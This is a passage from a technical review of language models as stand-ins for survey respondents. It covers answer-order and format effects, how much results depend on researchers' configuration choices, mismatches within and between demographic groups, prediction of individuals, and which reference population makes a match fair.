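The model that answers 50–50 uses no information about either group but looks far closer to the students. The model that answers yes 60% of the time favors the answer that most retirees give and most students reject, yet it still looks four times closer to the students. A model would have to answer yes more than 67% of the time to look closer to the retirees.

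Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data, where each model's divergence from a state fell as the entropy of that state's answers rose. They found it again with the groups in OpinionQA and the countries in GlobalOpinionQA, using the original studies' scores. The groups that base models matched best in Santurkar and colleagues' study, such as moderates and people with lower incomes, have answers closest to uniform. Two of the groups that the models matched poorly, older people and widowed people, have the least uniform answers of any age group or marital status. The models could therefore produce this ranking of groups without any information about the groups' opinions.

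The explanation doesn't cover every model. Before the researchers averaged over answer orders, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models did not follow the pattern on OpinionQA. A correlation with entropy also can't rule out that a model has some information about a group. Comparing the model with a uniform guess separately for each group is one way to look for that information. In the example, the model that answers yes 60% of the time beats a uniform guess by 0.153 nats for retirees and is 0.040 nats worse than a uniform guess for students, so the comparison correctly shows which way the model leans.

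### Order effects in newer models

Later studies disagree about which position models favour. *QSTN* (2025), a paper on software for running questionnaires on models, cites earlier work by the same team in which all nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. Larger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, were less affected by changes in the prompt. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. After reviewing such studies, *GYROval* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is disputed.

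The bias appears to be much smaller in most recent models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models change their answers under pressure from a user, listed the options in both orders. The models favoured the first option by only 2.1 percentage points, and changing which letter stood for which answer made no difference. All 33 sampled answers were the same for 83% of model-question pairs. GPT-5-mini was the exception, leaning toward the last option by 23 points when asked for a yes or no, and toward the first by 16 when it restated its view in its own words. Researchers therefore still need to test each model in the format they plan to use.

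Newer models also don't all tend toward uniform answers. *SocioBench* (2025) compared four models with real respondents on ten questions about family and health. Answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B were more concentrated on the popular options than people's were, while Qwen3-32B's were more evenly spread.

People's answers also depend on how a survey presents its questions, so some sensitivity to presentation could make a model a better stand-in for them. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models with five changes known to affect people, such as reversing the options, and three kinds of spelling error known not to affect them. No model reacted like people to all five changes, and every model's answers shifted significantly with some spelling errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo and its "instruct" version matched Americans' opinions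 almost equally well but reacted to the changes very differently. A good match on one version of a questionnaire therefore doesn't show that a model can predict the effect of rewording it. However, the models are old, and the study relied on known human trends instead of asking people the modified questions.

### How stable are cultural alignment scores?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) tested whether a model's apparent closeness to a culture persists when the format changes. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with four-point scales. In some prompts they reversed the scale, and in others they asked for an option's number instead of its text. Both changes shifted the models' answers, often by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

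Two countries picked at random typically differ by more than one standard deviation, about 0.16 here. But the paper's formula multiplies each format's average by its share of the answers before subtracting, which halves the difference when the shares are equal. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, the true shifts are twice as large as reported, and the conclusion that format can matter more than nationality is probably still correct.

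They also had the models judge pairs of cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They varied the rating scale, the role in the prompt, whether the models rated letters singly or in pairs, and whether the models had to explain their answers. Of 24 tests, 14 found a statistically significant effect. The largest effect came from asking for an explanation, which moved ratings on long-term versus short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for an explanation may alter the task itself, so this shift is weaker evidence of instability than one caused by reversing the scale.

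The choice of questions also matters. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then repeated the grouping with fewer dimensions. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance, both for the models' answers and for people's. Closeness to a culture on a few topics is therefore weak evidence of closeness on the rest.

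In their clearest example, the researchers retest an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The model again expressed unequal preferences on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose the neutral option in every comparison when one was available. The researchers conclude that the response format largely creates such preferences. A slight but real preference could produce the same results, because it would be hidden whenever the model chose the neutral option and exaggerated when the model had to pick a side. Either way, the forced choices alone can't show how strong the preference is.

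Telling the models to answer as people from a given country did not bring them close to human answers. With a prompt from an earlier study, the average distance between models and countries was 6.14 times the distance between countries. The ratio fell to 1.94 with a prompt that the researchers optimised on half of the questions. Some of the remaining distance may come from comparing a model's single answer with a country's aggregate, since averages of many people tend to lie closer together than individual answers do.

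### 252 versions of the same simulation

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured the combined effect of several reasonable choices by researchers. He simulated 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on whether the world is just and the other on gut feelings about Black and white Americans. He used nine models, five at four temperatures each and four at two levels of reasoning effort each, for a total of 28 settings. Combining these with three amounts of demographic information and three ways of grouping the questions gave 252 configurations.

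| Normalised Wasserstein distance | Just-world scale | Gut-feelings scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between halves of the human sample, average | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Between a configuration and people, average | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Middle 95% of configurations | 0.04–0.36 | 0.03–0.12 |

A researcher could therefore report either that models match people as well as other people do or that they match poorly, depending on the configuration. The human baseline is also easier for the models to match because each half had only about 42 people.

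No configuration was best for everything. How closely a configuration matched people on the first scale barely predicted how closely it matched them on the second (correlation 0.12). The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 in the human data, but the configurations' estimates of it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 0.24 with one set of choices, but raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed this to −0.18. The human value is also uncertain because the sample is so small. When Cummins used one half of the people to predict the correlation in the other half, the median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the models. The wide range of estimates is therefore stronger evidence of instability than the median error.

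Published results can also depend on the configuration. Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 reproduced the pattern of associations between answers in a US election survey, with a correlation of 0.72. Cummins repeated the analysis for 500 respondents with newer models and 66 configurations. Thirteen configurations produced too few usable answers, and the others gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84.

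Choosing the best configuration and reporting its score on the same respondents would exaggerate the match. Cummins therefore chose a configuration using half of the respondents and tested it on the rest. For the psychological scales, the error in the correlation rose from 0.003 to 0.381. For the election survey, which had a larger sample, the score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. Selecting a configuration can work, but it takes enough human data to tell whether the configuration scored well by chance.

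### Answer formats and ways of eliciting answers

The answer format can reverse a ranking of models. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested three small models on 158 OpinionQA questions about gender. Of the three, Mistral 7B matched people best when the models chose from a list or answered freely, but worst when they rated their agreement with each option separately. Gemma 12B did best on the ratings and worst in the other formats.

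Some of this reversal comes from converting ratings into shares. The study averages the agreement with each option and rescales the averages to add up to 100%. If average agreement with four options is 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, the shares are 45, 25, 15 and 15%, even if the model would choose the first option every time. This arithmetic tends to produce flatter distributions, which can improve a model's score.

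Ahnert and colleagues made the largest comparison of elicitation methods, using 32 million simulated answers from ten open models to questions from four political surveys. Each prompt described one respondent, and they averaged the predictions within groups such as women or residents of one state. The table shows how much each method changed the total variation distance between the predictions and real groups' votes, compared with reading the first token's probabilities. Kappa measures how often the predicted answer stayed the same when they reversed the options or replaced the options' text with letters.

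| Method | US 2016 | Germany 2017 | Germany 2025 | Kappa, models of 32–70 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-token probabilities | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| Single answer in a fixed format | +0.045 | −0.165 | −0.287 | 0.74 |
| Verbalized distribution | −0.028 | −0.219 | −0.296 | 0.60 |
| Free text, then classified | +0.072 | −0.174 | −0.306 | 0.76 |

Token probabilities did poorly in the German elections, which had nine or ten options, and about as well as the other methods in the US election, which had three. Verbalized distributions matched groups best overall. They had a lower kappa than single answers, but this may overstate their instability, because kappa uses only the most likely option and so counts a move from 51–49 to 49–51 as a complete change. Reasoning before answering did not consistently improve the match. Ahnert and colleagues recommend against using token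 probabilities to simulate surveys.

SimBench also found that verbalized distributions scored higher than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model Hu and colleagues tested both ways. With token probabilities, many of these models scored far below a uniform guess. The census experiment relied on token probabilities, so it is weak evidence about how well such models can predict a population's answers. However, verbalized percentages can also be too flat, so they don't remove the bias toward evenly divided groups.

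### Checks that separate the model from the test

Researchers should vary the order and labels of the options and report both the divergence of the averaged answers and the average of the divergences for each order. Suppose 60% of people say yes, and a model says yes 90% of the time when "yes" comes first and 30% when it comes second. The model's averaged answers match people exactly, so their KL divergence is zero. Computed separately, KL(people ‖ model) is 0.311 nats when "yes" comes first and 0.192 when it comes second, an average of 0.252. A second model that says yes 60% of the time in both orders would score zero on both measures, because its match to people, unlike the first model's, does not depend on the order.

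To claim that a model resembles one group more than another, researchers need to compare the model with a uniform guess for each group. They can also score the model's prediction for one group against the other group's answers. If a prediction for retirees fits students' answers just as well, relative to a uniform guess, the model has probably not used the information about age.

A claim that one model matches people better than another should hold across the formats and elicitation methods that researchers could reasonably have chosen. Cummins recommends plotting the result for every such configuration, and Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design before running the test. Researchers who tune the prompt or pick a configuration need to test their choice on human answers they did not use to make it.

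A result that appears in only one format can still matter if people use the model in that format. A company that screens job applicants by making a model choose between pairs of letters should care about the model's preferences in that format, even if they disappear when the model can answer "no preference".

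## Whether an overall match holds within groups

Researchers often compare a model's answers with the pooled distribution, which combines the answers of every group in a population. A model can match this distribution exactly and still be wrong about how every group answers.

### Two groups behind one average

Suppose a majority group makes up 80% of a population and a minority group makes up 20%. If 70% of the majority and 20% of the minority support a policy, overall support is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. Three hypothetical models predict support in each group, and each model's predictions also combine to 60%.

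| | Majority | Minority | Pooled KL | KL, majority | KL, minority | Average group KL | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 70% | 20% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Same prediction for everyone | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.022 | 0.335 | 0.084 | 0 |
| Exaggerated difference | 74% | 4% | 0 | 0.004 | 0.176 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| Reversed groups | 55% | 80% | 0 | 0.047 | 0.832 | 0.204 | 0.240 |

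(KL is in nats with people first, and the average weights each group by its size. Calibration error uses individual answers, not majority labels.)

The model that predicts 60% for everyone has zero pooled KL divergence and zero calibration error, like the calibrated but uninformative models described earlier. But its KL divergence is about 15 times as high for the minority as for the majority, because 60% is much closer to the majority's answers.

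This model's average group KL, 0.084 nats, is the mutual information between group and answer. Write wᵢ for the share of the population in group i, Pᵢ for that group's distribution and P for the pooled one. Then

mutual information = Σ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖P) = H(P) − Σ wᵢ H(Pᵢ).

The right-hand side is how much a forecaster's average log loss falls when they know each person's group and its shares as well as the pooled shares. On this question it falls from 0.673 nats to 0.589, a difference of 0.084. On a yes-or-no question, this mutual information is roughly half the share of variance in the answers that the groups explain, which is 17% here. When groups hardly differ, ignoring them therefore raises the log loss only slightly.

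If a model gives everyone the same distribution Q, whether or not it matches the pooled one, the algebra that separates calibration loss from grouping loss gives

Σ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖Q) = mutual information + KL(P‖Q).

Improving the overall match can reduce only the last term. To get below the mutual information, the model has to give different groups different predictions.

A low average of the groups' KLs is better evidence of a match within groups than a low pooled KL, which sets no limit on a group's error. But the average limits the error in small groups only loosely. If the average, weighted by population share, is ε, a group with share w can have a KL as high as ε/w, because w times its KL can't exceed the total. With an average of 0.02 nats, the limit for a group that makes up 5% of the population is 0.4 nats. A model could reach that limit by predicting 13% support in a group that is split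 50–50 and matching every other group exactly.

A campaign that relied on the model with the reversed groups would look for supporters in the group that opposes the policy most. The model's pooled KL is zero, the same as a perfect model's, but its calibration error reveals the mistake because the two groups receive different predictions.

### How much groups differ, and which ones

Real models often come close to giving everyone the same answer. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias*, compared models with three waves of the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. They divided respondents into up to 687 small groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and described each group's members to the models. On happiness, the median distance between two groups was 0.115 among people and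 0.033 in the answers of Mixtral 8x7B. (These are normalised Wasserstein distances.)

When a model's answers barely vary, its error for a group depends mostly on how far that group is from the model's usual answer. This distance explained up to 95% of the variation in error, and it mattered more than the groups' demographic characteristics in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question. The model's usual answer leaned in different directions on different topics, so no group was consistently the best represented. Boelaert and colleagues call this combination of low variation and arbitrary lean "machine bias".

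da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, reproduced these results and added a test of whether the right groups differ. They give a model three scores between 0 and 1:

- Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the model's and people's answers within each group.
- Adaptability compares how much groups differ. It divides the median distance between groups in the model's answers by the median distance among people, and inverts the ratio if it is above 1. Halving and doubling the real differences both score 0.5.
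- Structure compares which groups differ. It lists the distance between every pair of groups, once for people and once for the model, and computes the rank correlation between the lists. Negative correlations count as zero.

The combined score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers illustrate this with three equal groups, A, B and C, whose average attitudes on a scale from 0 to 10 are 4, 5 and 6. The last row of the table applies their formulas to one more case.

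| Model's answers | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same for every group | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differences exaggerated | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
| B and C swapped | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C swapped | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

All four models match the pooled distribution exactly. The model that swaps A and C reverses the order of the groups, yet it gets the highest combined score. The structure score uses only the distances between groups, and the swap doesn't change these because B is halfway between A and C. A low structure score does show that something is wrong, but a high score doesn't rule out a reversal, so researchers also need to check the direction of the differences.

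Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of getting answers, median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was only 0.06. The accuracy is unimpressive because predicting the average of all the groups for each group did at least as well in 157 of the 164 combinations. Models that varied their answers more between groups did not vary them in the right places either. Nine combinations with unmodified models exaggerated the differences between groups, and the rank correlation was above 0.1 in only one of them.

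A second survey of the same people would also score below 1 on structure, because the groups average only about 39 respondents and chance partly determines which groups look alike. The models' scores should be compared with the score such a survey would get rather than with 1, although that score is probably still far above 0.06.

da Silva and colleagues also tested whether training a model on a country's survey results helps. They trained six open models on survey questions paired with typical Mexican answers, leaving out the four test questions. The match to the average of the Mexican groups improved by 0.038, but the combined score within Mexico changed by −0.010. The change is too small to show that training did harm, but it clearly brought no benefit. This is what one would expect, since the training answers came from national totals and contained no information about how Mexicans differ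 from one another. The amount by which groups differed also became less realistic, with median adaptability falling from 0.62 to 0.42. A benchmark that compared only national averages would have counted the training as a success.

### A reversed age gap

Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, found real cases of reversed groups. A 2022 survey in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden measured loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9. In all four countries, adults aged 18 to 34 were 0.9 to 1.3 points lonelier than those aged 65 or over. The researchers had three models answer as a person from a given country and age group, and also estimate each group's distribution directly. The table shows average loneliness in France.

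| | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65+ | Older minus younger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | 5.05 | 4.06 | −1.00 |
| Mistral Small 4, simulated | 5.09 | 6.02 | +0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated | 5.43 | 5.19 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, simulated | 4.34 | 3.40 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, estimated | 4.95 | 3.99 | −0.95 |

Mistral's simulated young adults were about as lonely as real ones, but its older adults were much lonelier than real ones. In three countries, it reversed the real age gap under all three prompt wordings, making older adults lonelier than young adults, and Terra did so in two. This fits the stereotype that loneliness is a problem of old age, though the study didn't test that explanation.

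In France, DeepSeek got the gap in loneliness between the two groups almost right, but it underestimated loneliness by about 0.7 points in both. These errors cancelled when the researchers subtracted one average from the other. DeepSeek's figures for older adults are less certain because more of its answers were invalid. Neither a correct total nor a correct difference between groups proves that a model is accurate within each group.

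Simulations that stated the respondent's age were often less accurate than a single prediction for both age groups would have been. Any single prediction between the two groups' real averages has an average error of half the gap between them. Simulation had a smaller error than this in only one of 12 combinations of model and country, compared with 11 of 12 for direct estimates. As with opinion polls, the models were better at describing groups than at simulating their members.

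### Less variety within groups, larger differences between them

Researchers also worry that models portray the members of a group as too alike. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied this with 3,200 Americans and four models from 2023. Participants from 16 groups, such as Black women and people with impaired vision, answered open questions on topics like immigration and what life is like for their group. The models answered the same questions in the role of a group member, 100 times for each group.

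The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three. This may be partly because people rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated the models'. But the models' answers were also less varied on measures based directly on the text. Raising GPT-4's temperature didn't solve the problem, because its answers became incoherent before they were as varied in meaning as people's.

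Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training with cross-entropy, which they say rewards the more likely text. This explanation is doubtful because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a model minimises it by matching the full distribution of text, including rare answers. All four models had received further training after learning to predict text, and that training is a more likely cause.

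The researchers give a more convincing explanation for a second problem, which is that a model told to speak as a member of a group may imitate what outsiders think of the group. They suggest this happens because text that names a group often comes from outsiders. To test this, they also asked people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to. On several questions, the models' answers for non-binary people and people with impaired vision were closer to these imitations than to what actual members wrote. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border. Replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name typical of that group usually brought the answers closer to those of real members.

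A model's answers can vary too little within groups and also exaggerate the differences between them. Chen and colleagues found that their models came very close to the pooled US answers when the models stated probabilities. They also measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real attitudes to gender roles but 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. By the rule of thumb for mutual information, a model that ignored politics on the bank question would lose only about 0.01 nats, so exaggerating political differences is a much larger error here than ignoring them.

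These are extreme cases, and the typical excess was between 3 and 14 percentage points. Some of this excess may be due to chance, because the researchers estimated the models' figures from about 100 respondents per question and the human figures from thousands. The small samples also affect their finding that models inflate the gap between the highest and lowest group two- to fourfold. If five groups of 20 people all truly split 50–50, the highest and lowest would still differ by about 26 percentage points on average.

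This finding and the one in *Machine Bias*, that groups differed too little, can both be true because the two studies measure different things. Suppose two equal groups of people average 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. Group membership then explains 6% of the variation. If a model's averages are 5.2 and 5.8 and its standard deviation within each group is 0.3, membership explains 50%. The model has shrunk the gap between the groups, yet group membership predicts its answers far better than it predicts people's. The studies also described people differently. Chen and colleagues found the most extreme stereotyping for political views, which the profiles in *Machine Bias* didn't include.

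Models reproduce some differences between groups at close to their real size. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 37 models answered workplace questionnaires as Lithuanian employees, and the researchers changed one detail of each profile at a time. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, compared with a real difference of 0.46. Switching gender moved them by 0.06, and the survey of real employees found no significant gender difference. Models may do well on role because the literature they learned from often links management to engagement.

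### Whether the answers fit together

A model can match the distribution of answers to every question within every group and still be wrong about how answers to different questions combine. Suppose half of a population supports a tax cut and half supports a new bus route. The same half may support both, or each person may support exactly one. A model could match both 50–50 splits but get this overlap wrong, which would mislead a researcher using it to look for political coalitions.

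*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested two ways of making a small Microsoft model represent ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives: naming the group in the prompt, and training a version of the model on Reddit posts by members of the group. For each pair of World Values Survey questions, the study calculated whether groups that scored higher on one also scored higher on the other. It then compared the full set of correlations with the set from human answers.

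The trained versions matched the answers to single questions better than prompting did for eight of the ten groups. But their correlations had almost no relation to the human ones, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Prompting scored 0.16, though the sizes of its correlations were further from the human values. Two random halves of the human sample scored 0.999 when compared with each other. The test uses only the averages of ten groups, so it can't measure whether an individual respondent's answers are consistent with each other.

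*Plausible but Not Valid* tests this with 68 questions on attitudes to change, engagement and work performance. Its composite score covers the answers to each question, the correlations between them, the consistency of each scale, differences between groups, and how much attitudes affect performance through engagement. The study compares the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that involves no language model. The copula records the share of people who gave each answer and estimates how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlate. To create a respondent, it draws 68 random numbers with those correlations from a bell curve and converts each number into an answer, so each answer occurs as often as it did among real people.

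| Source of the 100 questionnaires | Composite score |
| --- | --- |
| Real answers of the 100 employees | 0.886 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.824 |
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.814 |
| Lowest-scoring language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.586 |

The best model only matched the copula, a method that doesn't use the meaning of the questions. The comparison favours the copula, which used other employees' answers to the same questionnaire. Which of the two scores higher also depends on how the score weights its parts. With more weight on group differences and the effect of engagement, the model led by 0.80 to 0.70. But a new questionnaire has no earlier answers to fit a copula to, so the result is mainly a reason not to use models to enlarge an existing sample.

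Simulated employees also answered too consistently. In 67% of the pairs of scales, compared with 33% among people, answers to questions meant to measure separate traits were so closely correlated that the traits were hard to tell apart. For the typical model, a simple classifier given one real and one simulated questionnaire would identify the simulated one 99% of the time. This consistency could mislead researchers testing theories on the simulated data, because the models produced significant indirect effects in four of seven cases where the real employees showed none.

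### From groups to individuals

The copula's respondents are random combinations of answers, so none of them corresponds to a particular employee. A single person is the smallest possible group, and predicting individuals is the hardest version of the test. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows why a model that matches the overall distribution perfectly may still be unable to predict individuals. Shuffling a model's predictions for a question among the respondents leaves the distribution unchanged but removes every link between a prediction and a person.

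They therefore subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the predictions and the real answers, and tested whether the remaining differences matched. In four datasets, the predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how people differed from the average. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

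Much of what the models missed was predictable in principle. In one dataset, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation around the average was stable between the two occasions. Of this, 6 percentage points came from people who gave higher or lower answers in general, and 55 came from people's reactions to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do. The model recovered about a tenth of those 55 points, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58% of them.

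More detailed descriptions helped, but not much. In another dataset, the share of variation explained by GPT-4.1 rose from 0.1% with no description to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier survey answers. A regression on the same records, trained on other people's answers to each question, reached 9%. The records therefore held information that GPT-4.1 didn't use, although it didn't have other people's answers to learn from.

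Training GPT-4.1 on human answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but made the predictions less accurate. The variation they explained in people's reactions to particular questions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The typical gap between the model's average answer to a question and people's average answer rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

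A pollster can estimate national support for a policy without accurate individual predictions, because errors about individuals can cancel in the total. A company that simulates a particular customer to decide what to offer them needs an accurate prediction for that customer. Ahn and colleagues found that of 52 published studies applying such simulations, 35 checked only average answers and six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of those six tested whether predicting the average for everyone would have been more accurate.

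## Whether matching a population makes a model fair

A model that matched the answers of every group in a population might still be unfair, depending on what people mean by "fair" and whether the population is the right standard.

### Four claims about fairness

Suppose a city uses a model to answer residents' questions about housing policy and to help decide who gets a subsidised flat. Someone who calls this model fair could be claiming any of the following:

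- Fair representation of views: its answers give due weight to the opinions that residents hold.
- Accurate description of groups: what it writes about tenants, landlords or immigrants is true of them.
- Equal treatment of users: residents get equally good help, whoever they are and whatever their politics.
- Just outcomes: the flats go to the people who ought to have them.

Divergence from survey answers is most relevant to whether a model represents views fairly. Even there, a low value shows only that the model weights each opinion in proportion to its popularity. Whether opinions should be weighted this way requires a separate argument.

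Researchers can check a model's descriptions of groups by computing their divergence from statistics about those groups. A survey of what people believe about a group is a poor substitute, because the beliefs may be false. To check for equal treatment, researchers can compare the model's answers to two kinds of user. The KL divergence between the two sets of answers is zero if the model answers both kinds of user alike, and computing it requires no human data. Judging outcomes requires records of who received the flats and what happened to those people, which comparing answers cannot provide.

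### The reference decides the verdict

Suppose women hold 10% of the jobs in an occupation, and three models write stories about people who work in it. The table shows the KL divergence of each model's distribution from the labour statistics and from an even split, with the model's distribution as the first argument.

| Women in the model's stories | KL from labour statistics (nats) | KL from an even split (nats) |
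| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | 0.368 |
| 30% | 0.154 | 0.082 |
| 50% | 0.511 | 0 |

The model that depicts women 10% of the time scores perfectly when the reference is the actual workforce, but worst of the three when the reference is an even split. No model can score zero against both references unless the workforce is evenly split.

*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) uses an even split between groups as its standard. In its benchmark, a model picks which of ten groups, such as ten nationalities, is most likely to fit a description. The descriptions can be flattering ("a strong job candidate"), damning ("an organized crime kingpin") or neutral ("a person who drinks water"). One of the benchmark's fairness scores is the KL divergence of the model's choices from a uniform distribution. The score is zero if the model picks every group equally often and ln 10, or 2.30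 nats, if the model always picks the same one.

A uniform reference makes sense here because a person's nationality is no reason to call them a likely criminal. But a model could get a perfect score by accusing each nationality one time in ten. A better answer would be that the question gives no basis for choosing. The score therefore shows whether a model favours some groups over others, but not whether it is willing to stereotype them. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that later work could replace the uniform distribution with references that depend on the context.

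Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, accept either labour statistics or an even split between men and women as a target, and leave the choice to the user. They asked four small models 100 times each about people in 39 British and American occupations, and compared the share of men and women in the answers with both targets. They measured the gap by mean absolute error, which equals total variation distance when there are two options. For British occupations, Qwen2.5-7B was off by 0.132 from the labour statistics and by 0.308 from an even split. Three of the four models were closer to the statistics in both countries. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, was about equally far from both targets. For Britain, it was off by 0.330 from the statistics and by 0.320 from an even split.

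The researchers then trained the models toward each target separately. They added a token for each gender, which the model produces before its answer, and used KL divergence to train the probabilities of these tokens. A second objective trained the text that follows to agree with the token. Qwen's error on British occupations fell to 0.093 for the labour statistics and 0.046 for the even split. Chance alone would give a perfectly even model an average error of about 0.04 over 100 answers, so little room for improvement remained on that target. When trained with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that uses preferred and rejected answers, all four models had an error of 0.500 against the even split, the same as a model that always gives the same gender for an occupation.

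Training can therefore move a model close to whichever target its developer picks, but it can't show which target is fair. Developers can often judge that from the purpose of the text. Someone who asks what share of American construction workers are women needs the real figure, about 4%. A publisher of school books may want stories in which half the construction workers are women, because children could take the stories as a guide to which jobs are open to them. Those stories wouldn't reflect the actual workforce, which is acceptable only if nobody uses them to learn its makeup.

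### Whose opinions should count

Comparing a model with opinion surveys also requires choosing a target population, which could be everyone in a country, the people who use the model, or the people its answers affect. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general product like ChatGPT, and note that for many open-ended questions it is unclear whether any data on response frequencies exist.

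These populations can differ a good deal. Suppose 70% of young people and 40% of old people support a policy. In a country with equal numbers of both, support is 55%. If 80% of a product's users are young, support among users is 64%. A model that matches the country underestimates the users' support by nine percentage points, and one that matches the users gives old people less weight than their share of the country's population.

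Even when people agree on the population, they must still decide how to weigh its groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* points out that no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. If the total variation distance between two groups is d, any one distribution must be at least d/2 from one of them. In the earlier example of a majority with 70% support and a minority with 20%, the distance is 0.50, so any one prediction misses at least one group by 25 percentage points or more.

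The pooled figure of 60% is 10 points from the majority's 70% and 40 points from the minority's 20%, while a prediction of 45% is 25 points from each. The pooled figure counts every person equally. Predicting 45% makes the error equal for both groups, but it would look like a failure when compared with the whole population. KL divergence can measure how far a model is from either target, but somebody first has to decide which target is fairer.

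### The case for matching opinions

One argument for matching is that it keeps minority views from disappearing. If a million people ask about a policy that 60% of the public supports and 40% opposes, a model that always gives the most common answer will give all of them an answer in favor of it. A model that matches the public will give about 400,000 of them an answer against it.

This argument is stronger because so many people use language models. An opinionated newspaper columnist competes with others, but a widely used model may give the same opinion to a large part of the population. Sorensen and colleagues cite research in which models' advice affected users' later judgements, and evidence that unfairness grows when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm, because a person it treats badly has nowhere else to turn. They argue more generally that AI systems should reflect and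 support human diversity, which many societies value for its own sake.

As with expert panels, matching a population's answers is easiest to defend when the model stands in for that population in a pilot survey, and harder when people ask it for advice.

### The case against

A model that matches a population will repeat its prejudices and false beliefs. If 30% of the public believes a false claim about vaccines, a model that matches the public perfectly will repeat the claim in 30% of its answers about it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* gives racist views as an example of opinions that a model perhaps should not match.

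Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers might exclude unreasonable answers and match the rest. But KL divergence counts the exclusion as an error. Suppose 15% of people give a prejudiced answer, and a model never gives it but keeps the other answers in their original proportions. Its total variation distance from the public is 0.15, its people-first KL is infinite, and its model-first KL is −ln 0.85, or 0.163 nats. A model that left out a legitimate minority opinion of the same size would get the same scores.

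Answering in proportion to a population's views is also not always fair to a minority. On a question that splits 95 to 5, a matching model gives the minority's answer to one user in 20. If the question is whether that minority should keep a legal right, its members could reasonably object to a model that recommends removing the right 95% of the time.

The most practical objection is that an individual user gets a randomly drawn opinion. If opinion is split 60–40, a person who asks twice gets contradictory answers 48% of the time. Similarly, a model that matched a divided panel of physicians would give patients opposite advice. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that calibration to a population doesn't guarantee a suitable response for any particular user.

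This objection applies only when a model samples its opinions from a distribution. A model that has learned the distribution can instead tell every user that 60% of Americans support a policy and 40% oppose it, and then give the main reasons on each side. No user receives a random opinion, and KL divergence can still be used to check the percentages. The model can also say which popular beliefs are false, which it can't do while imitating the people who hold them.

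*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* similarly describes its dataset and scores as "a probe rather than a benchmark", meant to help developers understand a model and users spot failures of representation. If the scores show that older people are poorly represented, a developer has a reason to check the model's answers on pensions or health care. But developers try to raise benchmark scores, and training a model to raise this one might lead it to express opinions in the same proportions as the population, including the population's prejudices.

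### Presenting several views or adapting to the user

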